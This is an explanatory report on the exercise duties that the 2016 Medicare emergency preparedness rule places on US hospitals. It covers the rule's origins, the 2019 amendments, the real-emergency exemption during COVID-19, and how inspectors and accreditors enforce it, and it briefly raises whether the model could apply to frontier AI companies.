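# Mandatory emergency exercises for US hospitals under the 2016 Medicare rule, and whether the model would suit frontier AI companies

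## What is the 2016 rule, and why was it written?

Since November 2017, nearly every hospital in the United States has had to keep an emergency plan and test it in regular exercises. The requirement comes from a regulation that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) published on September 16, 2016. CMS is the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, and oversees Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes. The rule also covers nursing homes, dialysis centres, home health agencies and a dozen or so other kinds of provider. *Emergency Preparedness Deficiency Analysis Provider Resources* (2026), by CMS and ASPR TRACIE, the federal health department's information service on preparedness, gives a total of more than 70,000 providers in all.

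The idea behind the rule is that an organisation whose failure in a crisis could lead to deaths should have to practise for the crisis, and should lose money if it does not. It could apply outside health care, for instance to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether it would suit them depends a good deal on how, and how well, it works in hospitals.

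### Why almost every hospital has to comply

Medicare pays hospitals it does not own to treat its patients, provided they meet requirements known as conditions of participation. A hospital that does not meet them can still hold a state licence and see patients, but it cannot collect from Medicare, and few hospitals could do without that income. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation Date Nears for HHS Emergency Preparedness (EP) Rule* notes that most hospitals participate in Medicare, Medicaid or both, and so must comply. Many outpatient facilities do not participate, so the rule does not cover them, though state or local requirements may.

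The rule sets the same conditions for every hospital that sells services to Medicare, whether it is owned by a county, a religious nonprofit or an investor-owned chain.

CMS wrote the rule under existing law. Section 1861(e) of the Social Security Act lists the requirements that a hospital must meet to join Medicare, and its ninth item lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services add others in the interest of patients' health and safety. When CMS (2013) proposed the rule, it relied on that item for hospitals and on similar clauses for the other types of provider.

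State survey agencies inspect providers for compliance on behalf of CMS. Private accrediting organisations, such as the Joint Commission, also check compliance, and CMS accepts their approval in place of a routine state inspection.

### The disasters and the nursing home reports

CMS said it was acting in response to a series of disasters: the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the Gulf Coast hurricanes of 2005, the Midwestern floods of 2008, the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, the tornadoes and floods of 2011, and Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The final rule, *Emergency Preparedness Requirements for Medicare and Medicaid Participating Providers and Suppliers* (2016), added the outbreaks of 2014, including Ebola, MERS and enterovirus D68, a respiratory virus that laboratories had confirmed in 938 people across 46 states. Health workers had said that Ebola made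 them fear for their own safety and that they wanted practice with protective equipment. CMS took this as a reason to require written procedures and testing ahead of time.

The evidence that existing rules were failing came from the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the department's internal watchdog, and was mostly about nursing homes. Senator Herb Kohl, the ranking member of the Senate's committee on aging, asked for a study after the hurricanes, and HHS OIG published *Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness and Response During Recent Hurricanes* in 2006.

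Federal regulations already required nursing homes to have detailed written plans for all potential emergencies, train their staff and hold unannounced drills. In 2004 and 2005, 94 percent of homes met the planning standard and 80 percent met the training standard. HHS OIG then examined 20 homes in five Gulf states that had been through Hurricane Ivan, Katrina, Rita or Wilma. All 20 had run into problems, whether they evacuated or stayed put. Transport companies did not honour their contracts, host facilities were unavailable or unprepared, and food and water ran short. Administrators at 5 of the 13 homes that evacuated reported harm to residents' health, such as dehydration.

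All 20 plans had met federal requirements at their latest state inspections. But six had no instructions for evacuating to another site, nine had no criteria for deciding whether to leave or stay, and 15 lacked information on what particular residents would need.

HHS OIG recommended that CMS write specific required elements into its standards and encourage nursing homes to work with local emergency managers. CMS agreed, but in 2007 it issued only a voluntary checklist of 70 planning tasks, which many providers ignored. HHS OIG's *Gaps Continue to Exist in Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness and Response* (2012) covered 24 homes that floods, hurricanes or wildfires had struck between 2007 and 2010. Administrators at 13 of them knew of the checklist, and seven had used it. The homes' plans included between 19 and 57 of the 70 tasks, and none specified enough drinking water for seven days.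 None of the 17 homes that reported substantial difficulties during the disasters had taken part in a community-wide exercise beforehand. Nationally, compliance had fallen slightly, to 92 percent for plans and 72 percent for training.

HHS OIG chose both groups of homes deliberately, so the counts say little about nursing homes in general. Nor do they prove that exercises would have helped, since the seven homes that coped may have skipped them too. What the two reports do establish is narrower and rather awkward for an inspector: a home could pass its inspection with a plan that was missing basic parts. Half of the 24 plans in the second study had no procedure for finding a missing resident, which the regulations expressly required, and inspectors had cited none of those 12 homes for poor planning. (HHS OIG allowed that the inspectors might have seen different versions of the plans.)

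The evidence on hospitals was milder. CMS itself described a 2007 assessment by the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's Center for Biosecurity, based on conversations with 133 health officials and hospital professionals. The Center concluded that hospitals' preparedness had improved significantly since 2002 and that exercises had become more frequent and better. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that health facilities had signed transport contracts before the 2005 hurricanes and then could not get vehicles because everyone needed them at once.

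CMS justified the rule for hospitals more by gaps and inconsistencies in the existing rules than by a record of poor responses. The existing Medicare conditions covered emergency power, lighting, gas and water, but not coordination with other providers, contingency planning or staff training. Some accrediting organisations asked for more than CMS did, while a few types of provider, such as community mental health centres, had no federal emergency requirements. CMS called this a "regulatory patchwork".

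### From proposal to final rule

CMS announced in December 2010 that it intended to write national requirements. As HHS OIG pointed out, it had still not published a draft in March 2012. It published the proposal on December 27, 2013.

In it, CMS described a problem that anyone writing such a rule will face. Very specific requirements go out of date as technology and threats change, but very broad ones may achieve nothing, as HHS OIG had more or less found in the nursing homes. CMS settled on a common core of requirements for every type of provider, using the hospital text as the template and adjusting it for the others. The adjustments reflect differences between providers, for example that a rural clinic can send its patients home in a flood when a hospital often cannot.

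The final rule followed almost three years later, a decade after the first nursing home report. The changes CMS made after public comment included dropping the extra generator testing, giving facilities more freedom to choose the type of their second yearly exercise, and letting a facility in a larger health system join that system's emergency programme (CMS, 2016). The rule took effect on November 15, 2016, and providers had until November 15, 2017 to comply.

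### The four elements

The hospital version is section 482.15 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Like the versions for other providers, it has four core elements:

1. Risk assessment and emergency plan. The provider works out which hazards it faces and builds its plan on the answer. CMS asks for an "all-hazards" approach, which concentrates on capacities that are useful across many emergencies while taking account of the location. A hospital on the Gulf Coast will worry about hurricanes and one in Oklahoma about tornadoes, but both need to cope with a power failure, a cyberattack, the loss of part of the building or an interruption in the water supply.
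2. Policies and procedures. These turn the plan into instructions. For a hospital they include how to feed and supply patients and staff, how to evacuate, and how to shelter in place.
3. Communication plan. The provider needs a way to reach its staff and its patients' doctors, with a backup if the first way fails, and a way to coordinate with other providers and the local authorities. Hospitals must also be able to tell emergency responders how full they are.
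4. Training and testing. Staff learn the procedures, and the provider runs drills and exercises to find the gaps in its plan. Hospitals must run two exercises a year.

The first three elements mostly produce documents, which the nursing homes already had. The fourth lets a provider find out before a disaster whether those documents are any use.

### How many providers the rule covers

Official sources count 17, 18 or 19 types of provider under the rule, and all three counts can be right. The rule covered 17 types in 2016. Congress created another, the rural emergency hospital, in the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2021, and CMS applied the rule to it, so CMS's *Health Care Provider Guidance* gives 18. CMS's *Emergency Preparedness Requirements for Medicare and Medicaid Participating Providers and Suppliers*, a statement on paperwork costs prepared for the agency's 2026 filing, gives 19.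 It lists rural health clinics and federally qualified health centres (clinics for underserved areas) separately, although a single section of the regulations governs both.

The same statement lists 4,417 hospitals in its 2023 data, of which the Joint Commission accredited 3,296, or about three quarters. CMS separately counts 1,341 critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly rural hospitals with their own Medicare certification category. The Joint Commission accredited only 325 of these. The hospital total is uncertain, because another CMS filing, *Hospital Conditions of Participation (CoPs) and Supporting Regulations*, gives 4,994. On either figure, hospitals are a small minority of the 70,000 or more providers under the rule.

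### HSEEP and the types of exercise

When CMS wrote the rule, the federal government already had a method for running exercises, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), which covers the design, conduct and evaluation of exercises of any kind in any organisation. The first volume dates from 2002, according to DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2007), and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) revised the method in its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Doctrine* (2020). An organisation starts by talking through its plans and moves over several years to more complex exercises, each of which builds on the one before, according to Fire Engineering's *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*. After each exercise, the organisation writes an after-action report and improvement plan, because the faults an exercise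 reveals may otherwise go unfixed. FEMA explains that this document records the organisation's strengths, the areas that need work and the corrective actions it will take, each with an owner and a deadline.

HSEEP has seven types of exercise, which the California Hospital Association's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill* sorts into discussion-based and operations-based. The discussion-based types are the seminar, the workshop, the tabletop exercise and the game; the operations-based types are the drill, the functional exercise and the full-scale exercise. Five of them matter for hospitals:

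- In a workshop, a group meets to produce something specific, such as a draft evacuation procedure.
- In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through a scenario with a facilitator. Nobody leaves the room.
- In a drill, staff practise a single function, such as evacuating one ward or calling in off-duty nurses.
- In a functional exercise, staff carry out their command and coordination tasks in real time against a simulated emergency, without moving real patients or equipment.
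- In a full-scale exercise, people and equipment deploy as they would in a real emergency, usually together with outside agencies such as the fire service.

According to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a full-scale exercise needs more support than any other type. It also usually needs a large site, with many activities going on at once and safety staff watching the props and special effects. In the preamble to the 2016 rule, CMS pointed providers to HSEEP for guidance on planning their exercises over several years, but the binding text for hospitals does not require them to use it.

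## Which exercises must a hospital run?

A hospital must test its emergency plan twice a year. One test is normally a full-scale exercise with other organisations in the community, and the hospital chooses the form of the second. The requirement is in 42 CFR 482.15(d)(2), which CMS amended in 2019. ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital (and Transplant Program) Requirements* (2021) sets out the amended text beside CMS's guidance to inspectors.

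### The text, clause by clause

The paragraph opens with the frequency: the hospital must conduct exercises to test its plan "twice per year". Three clauses follow.

The main exercise, under clause (i), is a full-scale "community-based" exercise in which the hospital must participate every year. The hospital need not organise it, and in many areas a state or local agency runs one that hospitals can join. If no community exercise is accessible, the hospital must run its own functional exercise. If a real emergency has required the hospital to activate its emergency plan, it may skip the next exercise due under this clause.

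Clause (ii) requires an additional exercise, which CMS calls the "exercise of choice". It can be another full-scale or functional exercise, a mock disaster drill, a tabletop exercise or a workshop, and the words "may include, but is not limited to" allow other types. The rule gives details only for the tabletop exercise and the workshop. A facilitator must lead the group through a narrated, clinically relevant scenario, with problem statements, messages or prepared questions "designed to challenge an emergency plan", so a meeting where staff only read through the plan would not be enough.

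Clause (iii) requires the hospital to analyse its response to "all drills, tabletop exercises, and emergency events", keep records of them, and revise its plan "as needed". The list oddly omits full-scale and functional exercises, though inspectors ask for those records too. The words "as needed" matter more, because they let the hospital decide whether a bad exercise calls for a change to the plan. The clause sets no deadline for the analysis or the revision.

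The paragraph also sets no standard of performance. A hospital complies in full even if its exercise goes disastrously, as long as it then writes up the failures and corrects its plan. This is reasonable for a test meant to find faults, since a pass mark would tempt hospitals to choose easy scenarios. But a record of compliance therefore shows only that a hospital held its exercises and wrote them up, not that the staff did well.

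The hospital has some freedom over the scenario, but its testing programme must be based on its own risk assessment, plan and procedures. A hospital that lists flooding as a risk should therefore practise for a flood at some point. CMS suggests that such a hospital test how it would announce a closure, track patients and move them safely to other sites.

### What changed in 2019

CMS published the amendments on September 30, 2019, in a package meant to reduce the burden of its regulations, and they took effect on November 29. The original wording is in the 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (CMS, 2018).

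| | 2016 wording | 2019 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exercises | Two, under the heading "at least annually" | Two, "twice per year" |
| Main exercise | Community-based full-scale exercise | The same |
| If no community exercise is accessible | Full-scale exercise at the hospital | Functional exercise at the hospital |
| Options listed for the additional exercise | Second full-scale exercise, or tabletop exercise | Second full-scale or functional exercise, mock disaster drill, tabletop exercise or workshop |
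| After a real emergency that activates the plan | No full-scale exercise for one year from the onset | No need to hold the next required full-scale or functional exercise |
| Staff training after the initial course | At least every year | At least every two years, and after significant changes to procedures |
| Review of the plan, procedures, communication plan and testing programme | At least every year | At least every two years |
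| Emergency officials | Cooperate with them, and document the efforts to contact them | Cooperate with them |

Hospitals still had to run the same number of exercises. The fallback became easier, since a functional exercise does not involve moving patients or equipment. The longer list of options for the additional exercise probably changed less than it seems, because the 2016 list was open-ended too. CMS mainly removed any doubt about whether an inspector would accept a drill or a workshop.

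The 2019 change to the real-event exemption can make a difference when a hospital moves the date of its full-scale exercise. Under the 2016 wording, the exemption lasted a year from the day the emergency began. If a hospital holds its exercise in the same month every year, the next one always falls within that year, so both wordings excuse the same exercise. But suppose a hospital runs its exercise in January and floods in February. Under the 2016 wording, its exemption would run out the following February, leaving ten months of that calendar year to hold the exercise. Under the 2019 wording, it can skip that year's exercise altogether.

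### Nursing homes and outpatient providers

Critical access hospitals have the same testing duty as other hospitals. So do psychiatric residential treatment facilities, which treat people under 21.

Nursing homes must also test their plans twice a year, and their exercises must include unannounced staff drills. In 2019 CMS let hospitals train their staff and review their emergency programmes less often, but nursing homes must still do both every year.

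Outpatient providers, such as dialysis centres, surgical centres and home health agencies, must run only one exercise a year. Every second year it must be a full-scale exercise, or a functional one if no community exercise is accessible. In the other years they can choose the type. CMS requires only a yearly tabletop exercise or workshop from organ procurement organisations, which recover organs for transplant, and from religious nonmedical institutions.

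### What counts as a full-scale exercise

*State Operations Manual Appendix Z* (2021), CMS's instructions to inspectors on the rule, defines a full-scale exercise much as HSEEP does, as one that involves several agencies and "boots on the ground" activity.

But CMS asks for much less in another part of Appendix Z, the entry on the exercise requirement (tag E-0039). According to the entry, as reproduced by ASPR TRACIE, facilities need not conduct a full-scale exercise as FEMA or HSEEP defines it. CMS will accept any operations-based exercise, including a drill or a functional exercise, that tests the facility's capabilities by simulating an emergency affecting both its own operations and its community. CMS allows this because large exercises with many agencies may take place only every three to five years, and the rule requires an exercise every year.

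This concession is broad. If a facility uses a fire drill as its full-scale exercise for the year, for example because wildfire is among its risks, CMS only encourages it to pick a different hazard the next year. Yet fire-safety rules already require some of these facilities to hold fire drills. CMS is also inconsistent about when drills count. Its separate memo on the real-event exemption lists them as suitable only for the exercise of choice, so one inspector might accept a drill as a hospital's main exercise and another might not.

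CMS has no fixed definition of "community", because settings and local agencies vary so much. The word can cover a rural district or a region of several states. The partners may be the fire service, police and ambulance crews, or neighbouring providers. CMS gives the example of a hospital, a nursing home, a dialysis centre and a home health agency that together test their plans for an evacuation or a long interruption to dialysis and home care. These providers should invite local or state emergency officials, but the officials are not obliged to attend. CMS sets no minimum number of participants.

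Before a hospital declares that no community exercise is accessible, CMS expects it to ask local and state agencies and, where appropriate, its healthcare coalition (a partnership of health providers, public health departments, ambulance services and emergency managers). If the hospital still does not take part in a community exercise, inspectors ask for a record of whom it contacted, when, and why it could not join one. CMS removed the general duty to document contacts from the regulation, but kept some of this paperwork in its guidance.

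Joining a community exercise is enough only if the scenario also tests the facility's own plan. CMS gives the example of a state exercise about a large road accident, with patients flown out. A nursing home might have no part in that response, so it could record that the scenario does not fit its plan and run its own exercise instead. When the scenario is an outbreak of infectious disease, CMS strongly recommends that every facility join.

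CMS does not specify how many staff must take part in an exercise or what their roles must be. It strongly encourages leaders and department heads to join, and it wants exercises to reach all staff and all shifts over time. Exercises should not repeat the same scenario year after year. A hospital does not have to use all its emergency equipment or involve a particular share of its patients.

### What the hospital must be able to show

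Inspectors ask the hospital's leaders how management and staff took part in the exercises. They also ask for exercise documents, such as the plan and the after-action report, and for evidence of how the hospital updated its emergency programme as a result. A sign-in sheet can show who attended.

It is less clear how long a hospital should keep all this. CMS gives several periods in the same guidance:

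- Inspectors review the most recent two years of exercise records for a hospital, and CMS recommends keeping at least that much.
- The passage on after-action reviews requires facilities to keep proof of compliance available for at least three years.
- The passage on staff training recommends keeping two cycles of records for both training and exercises, "generally 4 years".

A hospital that keeps four years of records is safe on any of these readings.

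Many hospitals belong to systems with several sites, and section 482.15(f) allows a system to have a joint emergency programme. The system must show that every separately certified facility actively took part in developing the programme, and that each can use it and complies with it. The programme must account for each facility's circumstances, patients and services, and include a risk assessment for the community and a separate one for each facility.

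Facilities in a joint programme can take part in the system's exercises, but each must document its own compliance. A head office therefore cannot run one exercise among its executives and credit it to hospitals that took no part. Similarly, if a hospital has several campuses under a single certificate, its testing programme must reflect the risks at each location.

### How the duty compares with HSEEP

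In the preamble to the 2016 rule, CMS pointed to HSEEP guidance, which recommends an annual planning workshop. The rule's text for hospitals mentions neither the workshop nor HSEEP. A hospital must base its exercises on its risk assessment and review its testing programme every two years, but it does not have to plan a series in which each exercise builds on the one before.

HSEEP and the hospital rule differ most in what happens after the exercise. In HSEEP, evaluators compare what they observed with the exercise's objectives, and the improvement plan gives each correction an owner and a deadline. Under the hospital rule, a hospital only has to analyze and document the exercise and revise its plan "as needed". The rule does not mention trained evaluators, so the people who designed an exercise can also judge how it went.

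In Appendix Z, CMS aligns its definitions of a functional exercise and a workshop with HSEEP's and refers readers to the HSEEP guidelines for more detail. According to ASPR TRACIE, CMS also notes in its guidance under E-0039 that some facilities may want to hold a tabletop exercise first, fix the gaps it reveals, and then run a full-scale exercise to test the fixes. This sequence follows HSEEP's step-by-step approach on a smaller scale.

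CMS is most specific about the after-action report. At a minimum, the report should compare the intended response with the actual one, record what went well and what needs improvement, and set out a plan with timelines for the improvements.

CMS recommends deadlines in its guidance, but not in the regulation. It is unclear how firm the recommendation is, because CMS says that facilities "may" complete the process. The guidance entry does not recommend trained evaluators, and a hospital can choose either a member of staff or an outsider to facilitate a tabletop exercise. CMS wants leaders, department heads and critical staff to discuss the lessons together, but it does not ask them to make a named person responsible for each correction, so a hospital could follow the guidance and still have a dated list of improvements that nobody in particular has to carry out.

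Nothing stops a hospital from using HSEEP in full, and one that did so would satisfy clause (iii) with room to spare.

### When a real emergency replaces an exercise

The real-event exemption applies when an actual emergency, natural or man-made, "requires activation of the emergency plan". CMS says in its guidance that the event must be large enough to require activation, but it sets no threshold for casualties, damage or days of disruption. Whether an event qualifies therefore depends largely on when the hospital's own plan calls for activation.

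The hospital must prove in writing that it activated the plan. Acceptable proof includes alerts to staff, records of closures, minutes of meetings, or a section 1135 waiver, by which the health secretary relaxes certain Medicare requirements during an emergency. The hospital must also hold an after-action review of the real event and build the corrections into its emergency programme.

The exemption covers only the next required full-scale or functional exercise. The hospital must still hold its exercise of choice, even if it had planned to use a second full-scale exercise for it. In both of CMS's examples for hospitals and other inpatient providers, the emergency occurs in March 2020. A hospital that ran its full-scale exercise in January 2020 can skip the one due in January 2021, but must still hold its exercise of choice in November 2020. A hospital that held its exercise of choice before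 the emergency and scheduled its full-scale exercise for November 2020 can skip the November exercise.

The exemption makes some sense, because a real flood tests a plan more severely than any simulation, and staff who have just spent a week evacuating wards may not need to rehearse again a few months later. But a flood does not test whether the hospital could cope with a cyberattack or a chemical spill. The exemption also removes the more demanding of the two yearly exercises, so the hospital can meet the requirement for that cycle with a discussion around a table.

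### The exemption during COVID-19

The exemption suits an emergency that ends after days or weeks. But the COVID-19 pandemic, which the President declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020, kept some hospitals under activated emergency plans for years. CMS explained how the exemption would apply in a memo to state survey agencies, *Guidance related to Emergency Preparedness* (2020), and revised the memo in June 2021 and May 2022.

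At first, CMS did little more in the memo than confirm that COVID-19 counted as an actual emergency. According to LeadingAge's *CMS Extends Emergency Preparedness Actual Emergency Exemption*, the June 2021 revision let providers still operating under their emergency plans use the exemption even if they had used it in the previous cycle. In the 2022 version, CMS told inspectors to treat an activated plan as meeting the full-scale requirement for each 12-month cycle in which it remained active, including later cycles. A hospital that had returned to normal operations had to resume full-scale exercises unless it activated its plan again.

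CMS gave the example of a hospital that activated its plan in March 2020 and was still operating under it two years later. The hospital could skip the full-scale exercises due in November 2020, 2021 and 2022, as long as it held its exercise of choice every January. If it had run its last full-scale exercise in November 2019 and returned to normal by the end of 2022, the next would have been due in November 2023, four years later. Its yearly tabletop exercise could also have been about COVID-19, since CMS suggested discussing protective equipment and isolation areas. CMS encouraged hospitals to keep running facility-based exercises if they could, but did not require this.

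The memo also clarified that each facility sets its own 12-month exercise cycle, which can follow the calendar year, the fiscal year or some other period, and that exemptions do not accumulate. For example, a hospital that faced a winter storm while its COVID-19 plan was active could skip one full-scale exercise in that cycle, and the storm did not entitle it to skip another. CMS lists the memo as having expired on May 1, 2023, but the exemption is part of the regulation and remains in force.

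### A three-year calendar with one flood

A hypothetical hospital beside a river schedules its exercises by calendar year, with its full-scale exercise every January and its exercise of choice every November.

| Date | What happens | Effect under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | The hospital joins a county exercise on a chemical spill | Meets the full-scale requirement for 2024 |
| March 2024 | The river floods, and the hospital activates its plan and moves patients | Excuses the next full-scale exercise; the hospital must analyse its response |
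| November 2024 | Tabletop exercise on a cyberattack | Meets the exercise of choice for 2024 |
| January 2025 | No exercise | The exemption applies |
| November 2025 | Drill: staff evacuate one ward | Meets the exercise of choice for 2025 |
| January 2026 | The hospital joins a county exercise on a train crash | Meets the full-scale requirement for 2026 |
| November 2026 | Tabletop exercise on an outbreak | Meets the exercise of choice for 2026 |

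The hospital holds five exercises in three years instead of six, with 24 months between its full-scale exercises. Its only exercise in 2025 is a practice evacuation of one ward.

The gap could be longer, because the regulation requires an "annual" exercise without fixing the month. On a plain reading, the hospital could wait until December 2026 for its next full-scale exercise, almost three years after the last. An inspector might object, but this schedule does not seem to break the wording of the regulation. For an outpatient provider, the gap can reach four years even on a regular schedule. In one of CMS's examples, a facility that ran a full-scale exercise in January 2020 and had an emergency that March could skip the one due in January 2022. On a two-year cycle, the next would fall in January 2024.

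Further emergencies extend the gap only if they fall in a later cycle. A second flood in the summer of 2024 would not extend it for the riverside hospital, because it would excuse the same exercise as the first. A flood in the summer of 2025 would excuse the exercise due in January 2026 and move the next one to January 2027. If a hospital on the Gulf Coast had to activate its plan for a hurricane every autumn, it would never have to run another full-scale exercise, and it could limit its tests for other kinds of emergency to discussions around a table.

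## Who checks the exercises, and what follows a failure?

Private accrediting organisations check the exercises at about nine in ten hospitals, and state survey agencies check them at the rest. Inspectors mostly read records of past exercises. If the records fall short, the hospital normally has to submit a plan to fix the problems, and CMS can end the hospital's Medicare agreement if serious failures continue.

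### Who arrives, and how often

In 2021, HHS OIG's *CMS's Controls Related to Hospital Preparedness for an Emerging Infectious Disease* reported about 4,200 accredited hospitals and about 500 certified by state agencies. Critical access hospitals probably depend more on state agencies, since relatively few have Joint Commission accreditation.

Accreditors reinspect hospitals roughly every three years. States inspect the other hospitals under targets that CMS sets each year, most recently in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Mission & Priorities Document*. No more than five years should pass between a hospital's inspections. CMS also sets a four-year limit and a three-year average, but states should plan for these lower priorities only once they have covered their higher-priority work. Most states must also inspect at least 5 percent of their non-accredited hospitals every year, choosing those they think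 most likely to provide poor care.

Nursing homes get far more attention from inspectors than hospitals do. States must inspect each home at least every 15.9 months, and about once a year on average, and CMS puts these inspections in its top tier of priorities. Hospitals may well be inspected less when money is short. CMS's preliminary allocation to the states for 2026, which covers inspections of many kinds of provider, was $353 million, about 3 percent below the 2025 base budget.

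Inspectors check the exercises as part of emergency preparedness during the regular health inspection or the fire-safety inspection, not on a separate visit. They can also check emergency preparedness when a hospital first joins Medicare or after a complaint. A state agency normally needs CMS's approval before it investigates a complaint at an accredited hospital. If it finds a serious failure there, CMS may order a full inspection.

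Disasters can interrupt the inspections too. In January 2026 CMS added instructions for state agencies to concentrate on immediate threats to life and safety when an emergency or a lapse in federal funding keeps them from working normally. Routine checks of a hospital's exercise records would then have to wait.

### What the inspector looks at

Suppose a state inspector visits the hypothetical riverside hospital in December 2025. CMS tells inspectors to review a hospital's exercises for the current and previous year. The inspector would expect to see records of the chemical-spill exercise and the cyberattack tabletop from 2024, and of the ward evacuation from 2025. To explain why it held no full-scale exercise in 2025, the hospital would have to prove that it activated its plan for the flood of March 2024 and show its analysis of its response.

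CMS recommends that inspectors go through the emergency programme with a member of the hospital's staff, who finds each document for them. The hospital can keep its records in any format. CMS does not require an outside official to approve the programme, although some states require hospitals to have the plan approved for a licence. The inspector also compares the exercises with the hospital's risk assessment, and could object if the hospital lists cyberattacks as a major risk but only practises for floods.

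As part of the inspection, the inspector questions the hospital's leaders and asks staff about their emergency training. Even a contractor who works at several sites should be able to describe their role in a disaster. These interviews are the closest a normal inspection comes to a live test, because CMS's procedures do not tell inspectors to watch or grade an exercise.

The inspector therefore relies heavily on the hospital's own account. A frank report on a chaotic exercise gives the inspector more to question than a flattering one would, so a hospital may be reluctant to report problems even though the rule does not penalise a bad performance.

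Outside inspectors may also never see some of the exercises. If an inspector comes every five years and looks at two years of records, the exercises from the other three may never be checked by anyone outside the hospital. With an inspection every three years, one year in three could go unchecked, although the inspector could ask for that year's records too, since hospitals must keep proof of compliance for three years. Nursing homes do not have this gap, because two years of records easily cover the time since the last inspection.

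Another weakness is that state agencies have to follow only part of CMS's instructions. HHS OIG's *State Survey Agencies Need Additional Guidance to Assess Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness* (2025) explains that Appendix Z has two parts for each requirement. State agencies must follow the survey procedures, which are short lists of things to ask for, but the much longer interpretive guidance is optional.

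Most of CMS's advice on running a good exercise, such as varying the scenario, is in the optional part of the inspectors' manual. The compulsory procedures mention the after-action report only as one example of a document that an inspector might see. One inspector could therefore ask a hospital about all these points while another, following the same manual, asks about none.

### From citation to termination

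Suppose the riverside hospital analysed its exercises but did not analyse the flood. The regulation also requires an analysis of real emergencies, so the inspector could cite the hospital under tag E-0039. The agency sends its findings to the hospital on a standard form, the CMS-2567.

What follows depends on how serious the finding is:

- A standard-level citation means that the hospital has missed a particular requirement but still meets the condition of participation as a whole.
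- A condition-level citation means that the failures are serious enough for the hospital not to meet the condition, which puts its Medicare agreement at risk.
- Immediate jeopardy is the most urgent finding, for failures that have caused serious harm or death or are likely to. Inspectors apply the same test to emergency preparedness as to any other condition.

A single missing analysis would probably lead to a standard-level citation. The hospital would submit a plan of correction, perhaps promising to review the flood response by a certain date and change its evacuation procedure if necessary. For more serious failures, inspectors may return to check whether the hospital has done what it promised. If it still does not meet the condition, CMS can set a date for ending its Medicare agreement, but the hospital can prevent this by showing at a revisit that it now complies.

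At an accredited hospital, the accreditor cites a failure under its own standards and follows up on the correction. It can withdraw accreditation, but only CMS can end the hospital's Medicare agreement.

Nursing homes face intermediate penalties. CMS can fine them, and its revised instructions on these civil money penalties took effect on March 30, 2026, according to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *QSO-26-03-NH*. CMS can also refuse to pay for new admissions, and by law it must do so if a home remains out of compliance for three months. A home denied these payments keeps its income from existing residents but has a strong reason to fix the problem quickly.

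Hospitals do not appear to face either penalty for failing to meet the emergency preparedness condition, so CMS seems to have few options between requiring a plan of correction and ending a hospital's Medicare agreement. It is unclear whether CMS has ever ended an agreement over this condition alone.

The threat of termination is large but hard to use. If CMS cut off the only hospital in a rural county for skipping a tabletop exercise, the penalty would harm patients more than the missed exercise. A hospital can also usually avoid termination by correcting the fault in time, and holding a late exercise is not difficult. For most hospitals, the everyday pressure to comply probably comes from the trouble and embarrassment of a citation, with termination as a remote last resort.

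### What CMS can ask of accreditors

An accreditor's approval counts for Medicare only if CMS has approved its programme, and its standards must be at least as strict as the federal ones. The Joint Commission can therefore require more exercises than the rule does, but cannot accept fewer. CMS notes in Appendix Z that some facilities schedule yearly full-scale exercises because an accreditor or a state licence requires them. Accreditors also have their own standards and inspection procedures, so the wording of the exercise requirement and the questions inspectors ask may differ from the federal versions.

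This arrangement saves the states a lot of work, but it gives CMS less control over when hospitals are inspected and what inspectors look for. In its 2021 audit, HHS OIG examined how CMS had designed its controls over hospitals' preparedness for infectious disease. It thought the controls were good, but that CMS had too little authority over accreditors to make sure that accredited hospitals were ready.

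CMS announced in February 2019 that all hospitals needed to plan for emerging infectious diseases. Because of the accreditors' inspection cycles, it could not confirm before 2022, two years into the COVID-19 pandemic, that every accredited hospital had updated its plan.

When the pandemic began, CMS asked accreditors to carry out special infection-control inspections, but they carried out none. State agencies did some of the work, but by August 17, 2020 they had inspected only about 13 percent of accredited hospitals, and none in 13 states. There was a case for staying away, since inspectors could have caught or spread the virus, and Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that the Joint Commission suspended on-site visits in March 2020. But CMS had no power to require accreditors to inspect, even where it thought an inspection was worth the risk.

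HHS OIG recommended that CMS change its regulations so that it could require accreditors to carry out special inspections, both after CMS issued important new requirements and during a public health emergency. CMS agreed and noted that it had expanded its infectious disease guidance in March 2021. HHS OIG closed both recommendations on March 5, 2026, as "Acceptable Alternative". This suggests that CMS took a different step that HHS OIG accepted, so it is not clear that CMS can now require such inspections.

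HHS OIG then examined how well the controls worked in practice. It released this second audit, *CMS Should Take Additional Actions To Help Hospitals Prepare*, on July 29, 2025 (LeadingAge, *OIG Continues Examination of CMS Emergency Planning Controls*). HHS OIG found that CMS had not ensured that inspectors were trained in the main areas of outbreak planning, or that hospitals' plans met the needs of all at-risk patient groups. CMS's guidance also left out the mental health of frontline staff.

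CMS agreed with all five of the resulting recommendations, "with some limitations". By July 14, 2026, HHS OIG had closed four of them as implemented:

- CMS should work with its partners to add outbreak planning to the training of state inspectors.
- CMS should require comparable training for accreditors' inspectors.
- Accreditors' standards should cover the needs of all at-risk patients.
- Accreditors' inspectors should verify that hospital plans address those needs.

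The fifth recommendation, that CMS encourage hospitals to consider the mental health of frontline staff in their planning, was still open, with an update due in January 2027. Three of the four closed recommendations concern accreditors, so CMS evidently has some influence over what they teach and check, whether or not it can send them out at short notice. None of the five deals with how often hospitals run exercises or how well they evaluate them.

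### Whether inspectors can judge what they read

An inspector needs little expertise to see that a hospital has written an after-action report, but it is much harder to tell whether the report identified the right problems. HHS OIG investigated this in a March 2025 study of nursing homes. The study is relevant to hospitals because state inspectors use the same Appendix Z for both.

HHS OIG sent a questionnaire to all 52 state survey agencies, and all replied. It also interviewed CMS staff and analysed the survey procedures for the 26 emergency requirements that apply to nursing homes.

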